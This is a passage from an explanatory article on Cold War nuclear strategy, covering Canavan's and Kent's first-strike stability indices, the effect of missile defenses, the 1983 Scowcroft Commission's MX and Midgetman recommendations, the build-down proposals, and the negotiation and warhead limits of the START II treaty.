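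| 100 missiles, one warhead | 0.30 | 70 | 76 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.02 | −0.01 |

In the third row, the side that strikes first is hit by only half as many warheads as it delivers, the same ratio as with 1,000 missiles. Keeping *f* at 0.7 would give an even higher index, about 0.89, so the index cannot have risen because the attacker chose to aim fewer warheads at missiles, which is the explanation Canavan gave.

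This happens because the formula counts harm not done to the enemy as a cost. When *L* is 0.5, a country that neither fires nor receives any warheads has a cost of one third, because its enemy is undamaged. A hundred missiles can do little damage to 1,000 targets, so every cost in the last two rows is close to one third, and their ratios are close to 1. If the attacker cares only about its own losses, so that *L* is 0, the same strikes give an index of 0.51 at 100 missiles and 0.60 at 1,000, which makes the smaller force slightly less stable.

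Canavan's result does not refute RAND's warning about cuts. It shows that small forces can do less harm whoever fires first, which is a good reason to want them, but one separate from stability. RAND's concern was that a treaty might remove weapons that would have survived a first strike, whereas Canavan's model leaves out submarines and treats every weapon as vulnerable. Canavan's *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, which adds survivable missiles, comes closer to RAND's view. It concludes that smaller and less vulnerable forces are not necessarily more stable, at least if each side still wants to do as much damage as before.

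An earlier Los Alamos paper, Canavan's *Evolution in Strategic Forces and Doctrine*, reached a gloomier conclusion. It found that deep cuts without missile defenses keep the index well below 1, because too few weapons remain to cover the targets. It also treated one minus the index as essentially the probability that somebody strikes in a crisis, and reported that this probability doubles as forces shrink. The calculation doesn't support that interpretation, because a ratio of two damage scores can show how large a fear of attack would justify striking, but not how often leaders would have that fear.

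### Choices inside the number

American analysts mostly used either the ratio of the two costs or their difference, and in the table both measures rank the forces in the same order of stability. Some Russian analysts, and others who reasoned from mutual assured destruction, looked only at *C*₂, the cost of going second. A country with a low *C*₂ would have little to fear from waiting out a crisis. Canavan objected that this measure conflicts strongly with the other two and leads to logical inconsistencies.

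In the table, 100 three-warhead missiles a side score better on *C*₂ (0.40) than 1,000 single-warhead missiles a side (0.50), even though the smaller force rewards the side that strikes first and the larger one does not. *C*₂ is lower for the smaller force mainly because it has fewer warheads. *C*₂ is therefore a reasonable measure of how bad a war would be, but a poor measure of whether either side has a reason to start one.

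The weight on harming the enemy, *L*, is harder to defend. Canavan conceded in *Evolution in Strategic Forces and Doctrine* that damage to oneself and damage to an enemy have no common unit, but justified adding them because the results depended little on the weight and nobody had suggested a better method. For 1,000 three-warhead missiles, the index does stay near 0.6 whatever *L* is. But Canavan (1997), in *Limits on Linearity of Missile Allocation Optimization*, calls the sensitivity to *L* "significant", and for small forces it is. With the allocation in the table, changing *L* from 0 to 1 raises the index for 100 three-warhead missiles from 0.51 to 0.88.

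With an index based on differences, a stronger wish to do harm can make a balance look less safe rather than safer. Canavan's *Stability of Nuclear Forces Versus Weapons of Mass Destruction* models a regional confrontation between a country with 60 nuclear warheads and one with chemical or biological weapons. When the second country's weight on doing harm rose from 0.5 to 2, it aimed less at enemy missiles and more at value targets. Where the nuclear side could reliably destroy its opponent's launchers, this change made the combined index twice as negative, meaning less stable.

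Kent assigned no loss to peace, although the formula would add the weight λ for leaving the enemy unharmed. Canavan later included that term, which makes the loss from peace *L*/(1 + *L*), or one third when *L* is 0.5. With 1,000 three-warhead missiles and no loss from peace, a leader should strike only if the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 61 percent. If the loss from peace is one third, that threshold falls to 14 percent. With 100 such missiles, it falls from 84 percent to about 1 percent. Few governments can want an enemy's destruction so badly that they are nearly indifferent between peace and nuclear war, so these low thresholds are better evidence that the weight is unrealistic than that an attack is imminent.

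*Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* also examined uncertainty about who would strike first. Each side had 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones with two warheads each, and the cost of peace was 0.38. When each vulnerable missile carried five warheads, the cost of going first was 0.33, so a side that was sure of going first would attack. But the cost of going second was 0.74. If each side had an even chance of going first, the average cost of entering the conflict was about 0.54, and both preferred peace. Neither had an incentive to enter unless its chance of going first was above 88 percent. This result is more reassuring than the bare ratio, but it requires both governments to recognize that they might strike second.

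A single index can also hide which side has the incentive to strike first. In *Limits on Linearity*, Canavan started with two equal forces of single-warhead missiles, half of them vulnerable, and let one side load up to five warheads on each of its vulnerable missiles. After an initial drop, that side's ratio stayed fairly constant. The other side's ratio kept falling, because it would face a much larger attack if it waited and could destroy the missiles carrying the new warheads if it struck first. The product of the two ratios also fell, but it doesn't show which side had the stronger incentive.

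The calculation also assumes that the attacker tries to minimize its own cost. A Los Alamos note, *Optimization of stability index versus first strike cost*, found that if both sides could be trusted to aim only at missiles, the index would rise by about 15 percent, but so would the cost to the side striking first. The note says it is unclear why a government that had already decided on nuclear war would choose to suffer more in it.

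### The effect of missile defenses

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses that could intercept Soviet missiles fired at the United States or its allies. Some supporters argued that such defenses would also make the balance more stable, and Kent's team used the index to test that claim.

Kent's RAND memoir describes a defense by the number of attacking warheads it could stop. In a hypothetical case, each side can stop 3,800. The United States has 2,000 warheads in silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea, and the Soviet Union has 6,000 in silos and 1,000 at sea.

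If the United States strikes first at the Soviet silos, it has only 1,500 suitable warheads, and the Soviet defense stops them all. The Soviets can reply with 7,000 warheads, of which 3,200 get through. If the Soviets strike first, they have 5,000 suitable warheads, of which 1,200 get through. Kent estimates that 800 American warheads survive in their silos. With the 3,000 on submarines, the United States can retaliate with 3,800, exactly the number the Soviet defense can stop.

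The Soviet Union therefore escapes damage from missiles only if it strikes first. Kent called this conditional survival. If it waits, the United States could fire all 5,000 of its warheads, and 1,200 would get through. The defense can stop the same number of warheads in any attack, so it is far more effective against a weakened retaliation than against a full first strike.

The team plotted the index for many combinations of American and Soviet defenses. It was low at intermediate levels, where American defenses could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet ones about 2,000 to 5,000. Kent called this region a sinkhole. The index was higher when neither side had defenses and when both had very strong ones. It was also high when only one side had strong defenses, because the undefended country would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second, so it had no reason to hurry, and the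 defended one was safe either way. The index can therefore be high even when only one country is able to devastate the other.

Kent once showed the chart to a senior official of the missile defense program, who pointed near the middle of the sinkhole and said, "This is where we want to be."

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought a very low level of missile defense might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without weakening either superpower's ability to retaliate. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. They also thought that any shift from offense to defense would require both sides to keep effective bombers, which missile defenses could not stop.

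Canavan disputed the general result. *Evolution in Strategic Forces and Doctrine* argues that the RAND analysis considered only defenses that attack missiles soon after launch, and that even these do not reduce stability, because they weaken first and second strikes about equally. A later layer of defenses could protect selected missiles on the ground, so that more survived to retaliate. With the right mix of the two layers, the index would rise toward 1 without ever falling. Canavan's *Crisis stability indices for adaptive two-layer defenses* is more guarded. It argues that defenses would protect some missiles, but not enough for them to retaliate strongly, and that most of the striking power on both sides would shift to aircraft.

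The two analyses differ mostly in what the defenses protect. Defenses covering a whole country help an attacker survive retaliation, while defenses covering missile silos help the victim retaliate. Canavan's safe path needs both kinds in suitable proportions, and Canavan warns that small silo defenses, deployed alone, could benefit the attacker more. Rivals competing to build defenses would have little reason to keep to those proportions.

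The Russian analyst Piontkovsky, in *The New Spectrum of Nuclear Threats and the Evolution of Strategic Stability*, defines traditional stability as each side's ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, even in the worst conditions. Any missile defense narrows the range of forces that meet this test, but how much this matters depends on the size of the defense. Under START II each side could still have retaliated with more than 1,000 warheads, and a defense that reduced this to 900 would have made no important difference. A much larger American defense could have made Russia doubt its ability to retaliate and tempted it to strike first in a crisis. Piontkovsky concludes that depriving Russia of a second strike would be against US national security interests.

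## What did the Scowcroft Commission propose in 1983?

By the end of 1982 the United States had designed the MX missile but had no agreed place to base it. Ronald Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to find a solution. In April 1983 the commissioners recommended deploying the MX and developing a small missile with a single warhead. They hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union would eventually move to single-warhead missiles. START II's ban followed the same reasoning ten years later.

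### The deadlock over the MX

An MX weighed nearly 100 tons and carried ten accurate warheads, which made it a powerful weapon against Soviet silos and a tempting target. Zwart (2012) recounts that planners once envisaged 200 of them, based so that they could survive an attack. Jimmy Carter's administration wanted to move the missiles among a much larger number of shelters in the Southwest, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying them. The plan needed a lot of land, nearby residents objected, and Reagan dropped it.

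On November 22, 1982, Reagan announced nearly the opposite plan, which was to put 100 missiles in silos so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones behind them. This "dense pack" plan relied on an effect called fratricide, which nobody fully understood. On December 7 the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 against paying for production. It approved money for engineering and flight tests, but withheld it until the administration found a more credible way to base the missile.

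Reagan appointed the commission on January 3, 1983, to examine the future of the ICBM force and recommend where to base it. Its members and senior counselors included former officials from both parties, such as Harold Brown, Henry Kissinger and Donald Rumsfeld. Miller (1983), in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, thought the real assignment was to find a rationale for the MX that a majority in Congress could accept. About 35 House members would have had to switch sides. Scowcroft later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the mood in Congress had been rancorous and that the commission had consulted influential members early so they would feel part of the process.

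### Why both sides had built large missiles

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces concluded that officials had set themselves a "virtually insoluble" problem. They wanted to deploy a few large missiles quickly, in one kind of base, under treaties that limited launchers, and have those missiles survive without help from bombers or submarines. Minuteman had come close to this in the 1960s and much of the 1970s, but only because Soviet missiles were then too inaccurate to threaten its silos.

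Arms control was partly to blame, because limits on launchers had encouraged both sides to build large missiles and fill them with warheads. According to one speaker quoted in *The SALT Process*, each side added about 3,000 warheads after the 1972 agreement. Putting ten warheads on one missile was also cheaper than building ten single-warhead missiles, since every missile needs its own expensive guidance system.

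Both sides therefore ended up with far more warheads than launchers, and cutting launchers could make this worse. Kissinger, a former secretary of state, gave an example in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a few weeks before the commission reported. Under SALT II, about 5,000 Soviet land-based warheads faced 1,054 American launchers, a ratio of less than five to one. Reagan's 1982 proposal for the START talks would have allowed each side 2,500 land-based warheads, which Kissinger estimated would be on at most 400 launchers, a ratio of more than six to one. An attack on 400 silos would also be easier to plan than one on 1,000. Kissinger acknowledged that the Soviets would have to redesign their entire force to fit those limits, so the second ratio describes what the proposal permitted, not an existing force.

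The commissioners made the same criticism of their own government's position and asked it to reconsider the launcher limit. They thought a treaty that counted an SS-18 and a small single-warhead missile as one missile each would be "destabilizing in the extreme". They considered less vulnerable forces more important than quick reductions in warheads.

Schelling came to a similar view in a 1985 essay, which Michael Krepon discusses in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Schelling complained that negotiators had shifted their attention from the character of weapons to their numbers. As in 1960, he wanted to encourage weapons that were "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption".

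### Three linked recommendations

The commission's first recommendation was to begin designing a single-warhead missile of about fifteen tons, which the press soon called Midgetman. Full-scale development would start in 1987, and the missile would enter service in the early 1990s. It would weigh less than a sixth as much as the MX and could be based in a silo or on a vehicle. The commissioners were especially interested in vehicles hardened against blast, because these could stay on military reservations in peacetime, while unprotected vehicles would have to spread out across the country to be safe from even a fairly small attack. Several kinds of base would also force Soviet planners to prepare several kinds of attack.

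Second, the Air Force should promptly put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos.

Third, the commission proposed that future treaties set equal limits on warheads "of roughly equivalent yield" and leave each side to decide how to carry them. Under such a limit, a country could not have more warheads by using large missiles, and it would be safer if it spread the same number across more launchers. Yield matters because a limit on warheads alone would allow a few enormous ones. Kissinger wanted a limit on throw-weight, the payload a missile can send toward its target, for the same reason. So did Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman who helped the commission win support. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC Backs Small ICBM* (1983), Aspin warned that with enough throw-weight the Soviets could blanket the military reservations with explosions and destroy the small missiles wherever they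 were.

The commission unanimously insisted that no part of this program would work alone, and the small missile did depend heavily on the treaty. Without one, the Soviets could have kept enough ICBM warheads to attack small missiles in silos even if they used up more warheads than they destroyed. Miller raised this objection to the small missile, and the commission answered that without a treaty the United States would build as many as it needed.

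The commission's program could have become very expensive. The commission put its cost at $19.9 billion over five years, in 1982 dollars, compared with $22.9 billion for dense pack. Only $5.3 billion of the $19.9 billion was for the small missile and research on its basing. The missile would not enter service until 1993, and the commission acknowledged that most of its cost would come after the five years.

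### Reducing the value of each target

The small missile and the treaty were both meant to make each side's individual targets less valuable. A single-warhead missile would remain a poor target however accurate the attacker's weapons became. The commissioners thought new techniques might make silos much more resistant to attack, but they expected accuracy to overtake any such improvement, perhaps by the end of the century.

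The commission applied the idea to submarines too. A Trident submarine carried around 200 warheads, and an interviewee in WGBH's *ICBM Modernization* expected a fleet of only about 20, with a dozen at sea at any time. The commission judged that submarines at sea would remain hard to find for a long time, but a Soviet breakthrough in detecting them would have exposed more than 2,000 warheads in about a dozen places. It therefore recommended research on smaller submarines with fewer missiles, to be built if the Soviets got better at detection. Kissinger went further and proposed moving to single warheads at sea over about 15 years, arguing that the Soviets could not be expected to accept American submarine missiles capable of a surprise attack.

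Another speaker interviewed by WGBH doubted that target value matters much. A single American port had long held perhaps 600 submarine warheads, which two Soviet warheads could have destroyed. If the chance to destroy 300 warheads with one had not tempted Moscow to attack, the speaker saw no reason why a three-warhead Minuteman would. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a favorable exchange ratio makes an attack likely. But the submarines at sea could have retaliated in either case, and the commission's MX proposal would have concentrated more warheads in silos, whereas nobody was proposing to concentrate more in port.

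### Earlier plans for single-warhead missiles

The idea of a small missile predated the commission. Albert Gore, then a congressman from Tennessee, had been arguing for a shift to single-warhead missiles since 1982, and three senators later credited him with stressing the need for this shift before the commission was formed.

Kissinger's version was more specific than the commission's. In the Time essay he proposed that both countries eliminate multiple-warhead land missiles within about ten years and keep perhaps 500 single-warhead missiles each, in silos or on vehicles as they chose. Because mobile missiles are hard to count, he thought the total should be large enough that hiding a few extra would make no difference. Better inspection would allow a lower total. Banning any missile ever tested with several warheads would deal with concealed MIRVs.

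If the Soviets refused, Kissinger wanted the United States to proceed anyway. After about 1990 it would deploy no more MIRVed ICBMs, and it would match the size of its single-warhead force to the number of Soviet warheads. The Soviets could then limit the American force by reducing their own. This plan answers the problem of surplus Soviet warheads better than the commission's promise to build whatever was needed, although it could have required thousands of missiles. Kissinger overstated its effect when he claimed it would "conclusively end the danger of a first strike". It would have removed the attacker's favorable exchange ratio against missiles, but not the fears and false alarms that might lead a government to fire.

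### Ten warheads in a vulnerable silo

Putting the MX in Minuteman silos contradicted the commission's own principle. One hundred Minuteman III missiles carried 300 warheads, and the MXs replacing them in the same silos would carry 1,000. If the Soviets aimed two warheads at each silo, and each warhead had a 0.8 chance of destroying it, they would destroy an average of 1.4 American warheads for each one they used before the change, and 4.8 after it. Kent writes in the RAND memoir that the deployment "actually reduced first-strike stability". He still admired the report as political persuasion, and was one of three witnesses a Senate committee could count on to speak well of it.

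The commissioners claimed that deploying 100 MXs would not threaten stability. They pointed out that the missiles had about the same total throw-weight and explosive power as the 100 Minutemen and 54 old Titans that would leave service. But the danger they had described came from concentrating warheads in a small number of silos. The retiring missiles carried 354 warheads in 154 silos, and the MX would put nearly three times as many warheads in 100 silos.

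The commission had considered other ways to base the MX. It thought that Carter's shelters would protect the missiles "reasonably well", but that local opposition was a serious obstacle and that the Soviets might add warheads faster than the United States could add shelters. Dense pack needed harder silos than anyone had demonstrated. Aircraft on continuous patrol, or tunnels deep underground, could not be ready in that decade. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) argued from the right that the commission had given up too soon. The paper welcomed the small missile but wanted a crash program, noting that the first American ICBM had taken only four years, and accepted the MX in silos only until the government could build shelters for it.

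The commission argued for deploying the MX anyway because it would help in arms negotiations and match Soviet weapons, and because bombers and missiles help protect each other.

#### Bargaining leverage

The commissioners argued that the Soviets would not give up their large missiles if the United States cancelled the only new ICBM it could have ready in the 1980s. They cited as a precedent the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which they believed the Soviets had signed only because the United States was building its own defenses. They also argued that cancelling the MX would look like a failure of will after four presidents had endorsed it and the government had spent $5 billion on it.

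Miller found the bargaining argument plausible and impossible to disprove, but saw no reason why the MX should be the only American weapon that could bring the Soviets to an agreement. The two sides had reached both SALT agreements despite large differences between their forces. Miller also noted that when the Kremlin decided against buying the ineffective SS-16 missile, Americans did not conclude that it lacked will. One hundred MXs were also a small bargaining chip. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan said that the Soviets had deployed more than 1,200 ICBM warheads over the previous year, more than the whole MX program would provide.

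A bargaining chip also has to be something its owner will give up. Kissinger proposed that the United States postpone the MX if the Soviets agreed to destroy their SS-18s over three years starting in 1986, and abandon it once the last SS-18 was gone. The commission offered no such trade, and it gave the MX military roles that would have made it harder to give up. START II later required both countries to give up these missiles, which lends the bargaining-chip argument some support. But the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, and it is hard to say how much the MX contributed.

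#### Matching Soviet weapons

The Soviets could quickly destroy hardened American targets such as silos and command bunkers, but the United States could not do the same to Soviet targets. The commission feared that this might embolden Soviet leaders to threaten Western Europe with a conventional or limited nuclear attack. Kissinger asked why people considered the Soviet ability to destroy silos compatible with stability but saw a much smaller American ability as a danger to it. General Bennie Davis, head of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and ICBMs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that only the MX could threaten the newest Soviet silos for the time being. He also said he rated deterrence "more important" than survivability.

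Miller replied that the submarine-launched Trident II missile would do much the same job by the late 1980s. The United States could also reduce the value of the Soviet advantage by relying less on silos, as the commission itself recommended for the long run.

The commissioners said that 100 MXs would be enough for limited attacks but too few to strike all the Soviet ICBMs. The MXs would carry 1,000 warheads, and the Soviets had nearly 1,400 launchers. But the Soviets had also concentrated their warheads. By the SALT counting figures in Kent's memoir, their 308 SS-18s and 330 SS-19s carried about four-fifths of their ICBM warheads. Aiming two MX warheads at each SS-18 and one at each SS-19 would take 946. The MX therefore gave the Soviets another reason to fire their silo-based missiles early, although it did not give the United States a disarming first strike, because a successful attack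 would still leave the Soviets other ICBMs and their missile submarines.

The commission's definition of stability also requires that no power feel compelled to launch its weapons to avoid losing them. The MX increased that pressure and the reward for striking first. It also failed both halves of Schelling's test, because it was vulnerable to a first strike and useful for carrying one out. The small missile passed only in part, because the commission wanted it to be accurate enough to destroy hardened targets.

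#### Bombers and missiles together

The commission's most original reply was about timing. Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, but the Soviets needed ICBMs to destroy silos, and those took much longer to arrive. The Soviets therefore had two main ways to attack both the bombers and the silos.

The Soviets could make all the warheads arrive together by launching their submarine missiles later than their ICBMs. The United States would then detect the ICBM launch and order its bombers into the air, and most of those on alert would escape. If the Soviets instead launched everything together, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases first, and the American ICBMs would remain intact in their silos for more than a quarter of an hour afterward. The president could launch them in that interval on the evidence of nuclear explosions on American soil,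 without having to trust a radar signal.

This is a good reason to doubt that the Soviets could destroy both forces at once. It also means the United States would respond to an uncertain warning by sending up bombers, which it could recall, and would launch missiles only after explosions. But in either case the Soviets could expect to destroy one of the two forces. The MXs would survive the second attack only if the president launched them almost immediately. If a missile needed seven minutes to reach a safe altitude, as analysts had estimated for Minuteman, the president had eight or nine minutes to decide.

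The Soviets could also attack the ICBM fields and leave the bomber bases alone at first. In a footnote, the commission recognized this as an exception and relied on the other American forces and the uncertainties of such an attack to deter it. Norman Dicks, a Democratic congressman who supported the compromise, says in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviets could not consider a preemptive attack because of the bombers and submarines. He adds that many others still wanted ICBMs that could survive by themselves, so that the missiles would not "draw fire" in a crisis.

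The protection was also temporary, because the commissioners expected submarine missiles to become accurate enough to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s. Soviet submarines with such missiles could have attacked silos and bomber bases at the same moment. The argument therefore shows that the vulnerability of American silos was less urgent than Reagan had claimed in the previous few years. It applies equally to the Minutemen already in those silos, so it is not a reason to replace three-warhead missiles with ten-warhead ones.

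### The build-down

While the commission was trying to save the MX, Senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy were looking for a treaty rule that would reward safer weapons. On April 29, 1983, they wrote to Reagan in support of the commission. In the letter, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes, they proposed a "build-down" in which each country would retire two warheads for every new one it deployed.

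Kent told Nunn that the rule had a basic flaw. A country that deployed nothing new would not have to retire anything, so the rule could freeze old forces in place. It would also penalize a country for replacing vulnerable missiles with safer ones. As Kent remembers it, the original plan traded missiles and bombers rather than warheads, which would also have let a country replace two small missiles with one large one. Nunn asked Kent for a better version.

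The result was the "double build-down", which the three senators sent to Scowcroft on September 9, 1983, in a letter now at the Reagan Library. Each side would cut its 8,000 to 9,000 ballistic missile warheads to about 5,000. The pace would depend on how fast it deployed new missiles or on a fixed annual percentage, whichever produced the larger cut, so a country could no longer avoid reductions by not deploying new missiles. The number of old warheads a country had to destroy would also depend on the type of new weapon. It might have to destroy three for each new warhead on a MIRVed ICBM, but fewer for each small single-warhead missile.

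The second build-down would halve each side's total destructive capacity, including bombers. Kent and two RAND colleagues measured this capacity in "standard weapon stations", based on a missile's throw-weight or the number of warheads it had released in tests, whichever gave the higher figure. An SS-18 counted as 20 stations, a Minuteman III as three, and a B-52 with cruise missiles as 19.5. In mid-1983 the totals were about 13,700 for the United States, excluding retired bombers, and 16,000 for the Soviet Union. The measure counted a Soviet advantage in large missiles and an American advantage in bombers on the same scale.

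Counting stations did not by itself favor single-warhead missiles. The figures in Kent's tables imply two stations for each metric ton of throw-weight on a single-warhead missile. The Air Force wanted a throw-weight of 1,300 pounds for Midgetman, which would have counted as about 1.2 stations for its one warhead. An MX would have counted as ten stations, or one per warhead. The incentive to move away from MIRVs had to come from the replacement penalties.

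Reagan endorsed the double build-down at a Rose Garden ceremony and told the American delegation to present it in Geneva. The Soviets walked out of the talks to protest new American missiles in Europe. By the time negotiations became promising again, Kent had moved on to other work, and he knows of no treaty that adopted weapon stations.

### What became of the small missile

By July 1983 Congress and the Air Force were arguing about Midgetman's weight. The Air Force's preliminary studies suggested that a warhead and guidance system able to destroy hardened targets might require a missile of up to 39,000 pounds, compared with the commission's 30,000. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force was trying to kill the program by making the missile too big. They threatened to restrict the MX unless the Air Force kept Midgetman to the lower weight and started work at once. Davis denied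 any opposition to Midgetman, but warned that the people needed to operate and guard mobile missiles would make them very expensive.

The administration's arms control policy then began to work against Midgetman. In November 1985, a circulating Air Force analysis favored a mobile single-warhead missile, but the administration was proposing to ban all mobile ICBMs, according to The New York Times' *2 Panels Urge a Halt in Nuclear Testing* (1985). The ban would have confined Midgetman to silos, which the commission expected to become vulnerable. Nicholas Mavroules, a Democratic congressman who opposed the MX, told WGBH that Midgetman had been a "ploy" to win votes for the MX, and that the administration now wanted to eliminate the smaller missile and ask for more MXs.

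Supporters of both missiles got less than they wanted. Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, all in existing silos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On*, by October 1989 the Air Force had accepted that it would never get the full 100, and Midgetman's supporters had conceded that politics would delay their missile for some time. George H. W. Bush ended work on the mobile version of Midgetman in September 1991 and cancelled the rest of the program in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved.

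## What did START II ban, and how were its terms agreed?

In September 1991, Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union eliminate all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. He urged the two countries to "seek early agreement" on this, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. He ended work on the mobile Midgetman the same month. He also halted a plan to put MX missiles on trains, although The Christian Science Monitor's *Bush Makes Historic Call To Cut A-Arms* reported that the Senate had voted against the plan the week before.

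Some specialists interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Experts React Favorably* said the idea was at least a decade old. Cornell physicist Kurt Gottfried said it "isn't going to fly" because the Soviets would have to give up three warheads for every American one.

### Yeltsin's counteroffer

After the Soviet Union dissolved that December, Bush tried again with Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. In January 1992 Bush proposed a complete ban on MIRVed ICBMs and a limit of 4,700 actual warheads on each side, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. That was little more than half the 8,500 the United States could have kept under START I. He also offered to cut the number of warheads on American Trident submarines by a third.

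Yeltsin accepted the ban in principle but considered the terms unfair, because they mainly cut the strongest part of Russia's forces and left the United States ahead in submarines and bombers. Even at the end of 1994, ICBMs carried 58 percent of Russia's strategic warheads and 23 percent of America's, according to estimates the committee printed.

Yeltsin answered with a more radical plan in a letter to Bush on January 27, proposing to eliminate multiple warheads on submarines as well as on land. *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2023) describes the letter from declassified documents. Kissinger had suggested the same end point in 1983. The eighteen American Trident submarines had 432 missiles with eight warheads each, so a limit of one warhead per missile would have cut their total from 3,456 warheads to 432.

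James Baker, the American secretary of state, told the commander of the former Soviet forces, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, that a total ban would be very costly. Shaposhnikov replied that the two countries needed to maintain parity, with the Americans emphasizing forces at sea and the Russians forces on land. He thought the United States would have "too many" submarine warheads even if both sides carried out Bush's proposals. When Yeltsin visited Camp David on February 1, Bush welcomed the end of MIRVed missiles on land but declined to extend a ban to those at sea.

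Submarines at sea are very hard to find, which was a good argument for exempting them from the ban. The exemption also protected the weapons in which the United States led, so Yeltsin had reason to ask for something in return.

### The June 1992 agreement

Over the following months, Russia stopped insisting on a ban on multiple-warhead missiles at sea, and the United States accepted deeper cuts to its submarine force and a lower overall ceiling. Baker worked out the terms with the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, and then had to persuade his colleagues. In his memoirs, as Savranskaya and Blanton recount, he describes a fight with Scowcroft, by then Bush's national security adviser, Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, and Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military wanted more warheads because it had a long list of targets. Baker told them that the Russians were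 offering "zero MIRVed ICBMs, and without eliminating MIRVed SLBMs", and that it would be foolish to lose this for a higher total.

The final terms limited submarine warheads to 1,750, which required the United States to remove about half of the 3,456 Trident warheads it had planned to keep under START I. Bush's January offer to remove a third would have left about 2,300.

Bush and Yeltsin announced the agreement in the White House Rose Garden on June 16. Each country would reduce its strategic forces to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and choose its own number within that range. In the Bush Library transcript (1992), Yeltsin said that they were "departing from the ominous parity", in which each country strained to match the other, and that the effort had helped to impoverish half of Russia's population. When a reporter asked why friends would still need 7,000 warheads between them, Yeltsin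 answered that only the enormous cost of dismantling weapons had kept the number that high. This was at best a partial explanation, since Baker had just spent weeks arguing with officials who thought the number was too low.

The next day the two presidents signed a Joint Understanding, a page of terms for their diplomats to turn into a treaty. The text at the Bush Library already contains all of START II's warhead ceilings. It says the two sides would make the reductions by eliminating launchers and bombers under START I's procedures, and by removing warheads from existing missiles other than the SS-18.

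### The December concessions

In the autumn Russia proposed several departures from the June terms. American officials worried that some of them could allow "breakout", in which a country that has kept the means to do so rapidly expands its forces beyond a treaty's limits. Russia's main concern was money. It had to replace most of its land-based force with single-warhead missiles during an economic collapse, and wanted to reuse some of its existing missiles and silos.

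Bush had lost the November election and would leave office on January 20. In the last weeks of December, his negotiators made two concessions, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations calls significant. Russia could keep 105 of its 170 SS-19 missiles if it reduced each from six warheads to one, and it could put new single-warhead missiles into 90 of the 154 SS-18 silos that START I allowed it. In return, Russia agreed to destroy every SS-18 missile and to alter those 90 silos in ways that would be hard to reverse.

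The two halves of the exchange depended on each other. START I required countries to destroy launchers but in most cases let them keep the missiles. A stored SS-18 is of little military use if its silo has been destroyed, but it could be a serious danger if 90 silos remained that might hold it again.

Bush and Yeltsin signed the treaty in Moscow on January 3, 1993. Negotiators had settled many of the data-exchange categories only a few days earlier. At the signing, Yeltsin said that Russia had 9,915 strategic warheads, and that Russia would make its deepest cuts in ICBMs and the United States in submarine missiles and bombers (*The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia in Moscow*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993).

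### The limits

The treaty went to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations later that month. Article I sets two rounds of reductions:

| Warheads allowed to each side | START I | START II, phase one | START II, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,000 | 4,250 | 3,500 |
| On MIRVed ICBMs | no separate limit | 1,200 | 0 |
| On heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 650 | 0 |
| On SLBMs | no separate limit | 2,160 | 1,750 |

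The smaller limits fit inside the larger ones, so the 650 warheads allowed on heavy ICBMs counted toward the 1,200 allowed on MIRVed ICBMs. The totals for START I and START II are not directly comparable, because START I counted most bombers as carrying far fewer warheads than their real load.

Article I expresses the totals as ranges, 3,800 to 4,250 in phase one and 3,000 to 3,500 in phase two. The U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), which the Bush administration submitted with the treaty, explains that only the upper figures were legally binding and that the lower ones showed roughly what the two governments had in mind. Either country could go below 3,000. Yeltsin's departure from parity therefore meant that neither side had to match the other, though both had the same ceiling.

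Phase one would end seven years after START I took effect, which turned out to be December 2001. The deadline for phase two was January 1, 2003, or the end of 2000 if the United States agreed soon enough on a program to help Russia pay for the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1997 protocol would have moved the deadlines to the end of 2004 and the end of 2007.

The interim limit of 650 allowed Russia 65 SS-18s. To come down from 308, Russia would have had to eliminate or convert about 35 silos a year, compared with the minimum of 22 a year under START I. The treaty required each country to sustain its reductions throughout the period but did not fix an annual rate, partly because some reductions come in large steps. For example, a country received no credit for removing warheads from ICBMs until it had done so for every missile at a base.

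### How a missile could become single-warhead

Both START treaties counted the warheads attributed to a missile, so a country could not lower that count by quietly removing some. It had to follow the treaty's rules for downloading, which means taking warheads off a deployed missile.

START I let each side download, or remove from its missiles, no more than 1,250 warheads in total and no more than four from any one missile. START II dropped the overall limit. The United States needed this change because cutting each of its 432 Trident missiles from eight warheads to four would alone remove 1,728. But START II kept the limit of four per missile, and this largely determined which land missiles could be kept under the ban.

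| Missile | Attributed warheads | What its owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 3 | Keep all of them with one warhead each |
| MX (US) | 10 | Eliminate or convert the silos |
| SS-19 (Russia) | 6 | Keep 105 with one warhead each, and eliminate or convert the other 65 silos |
| SS-24 (Russia) | 10 | Eliminate or convert the launchers |
| SS-18 (Russia) | 10 | Destroy all the missiles, and convert up to 90 silos for a smaller one |

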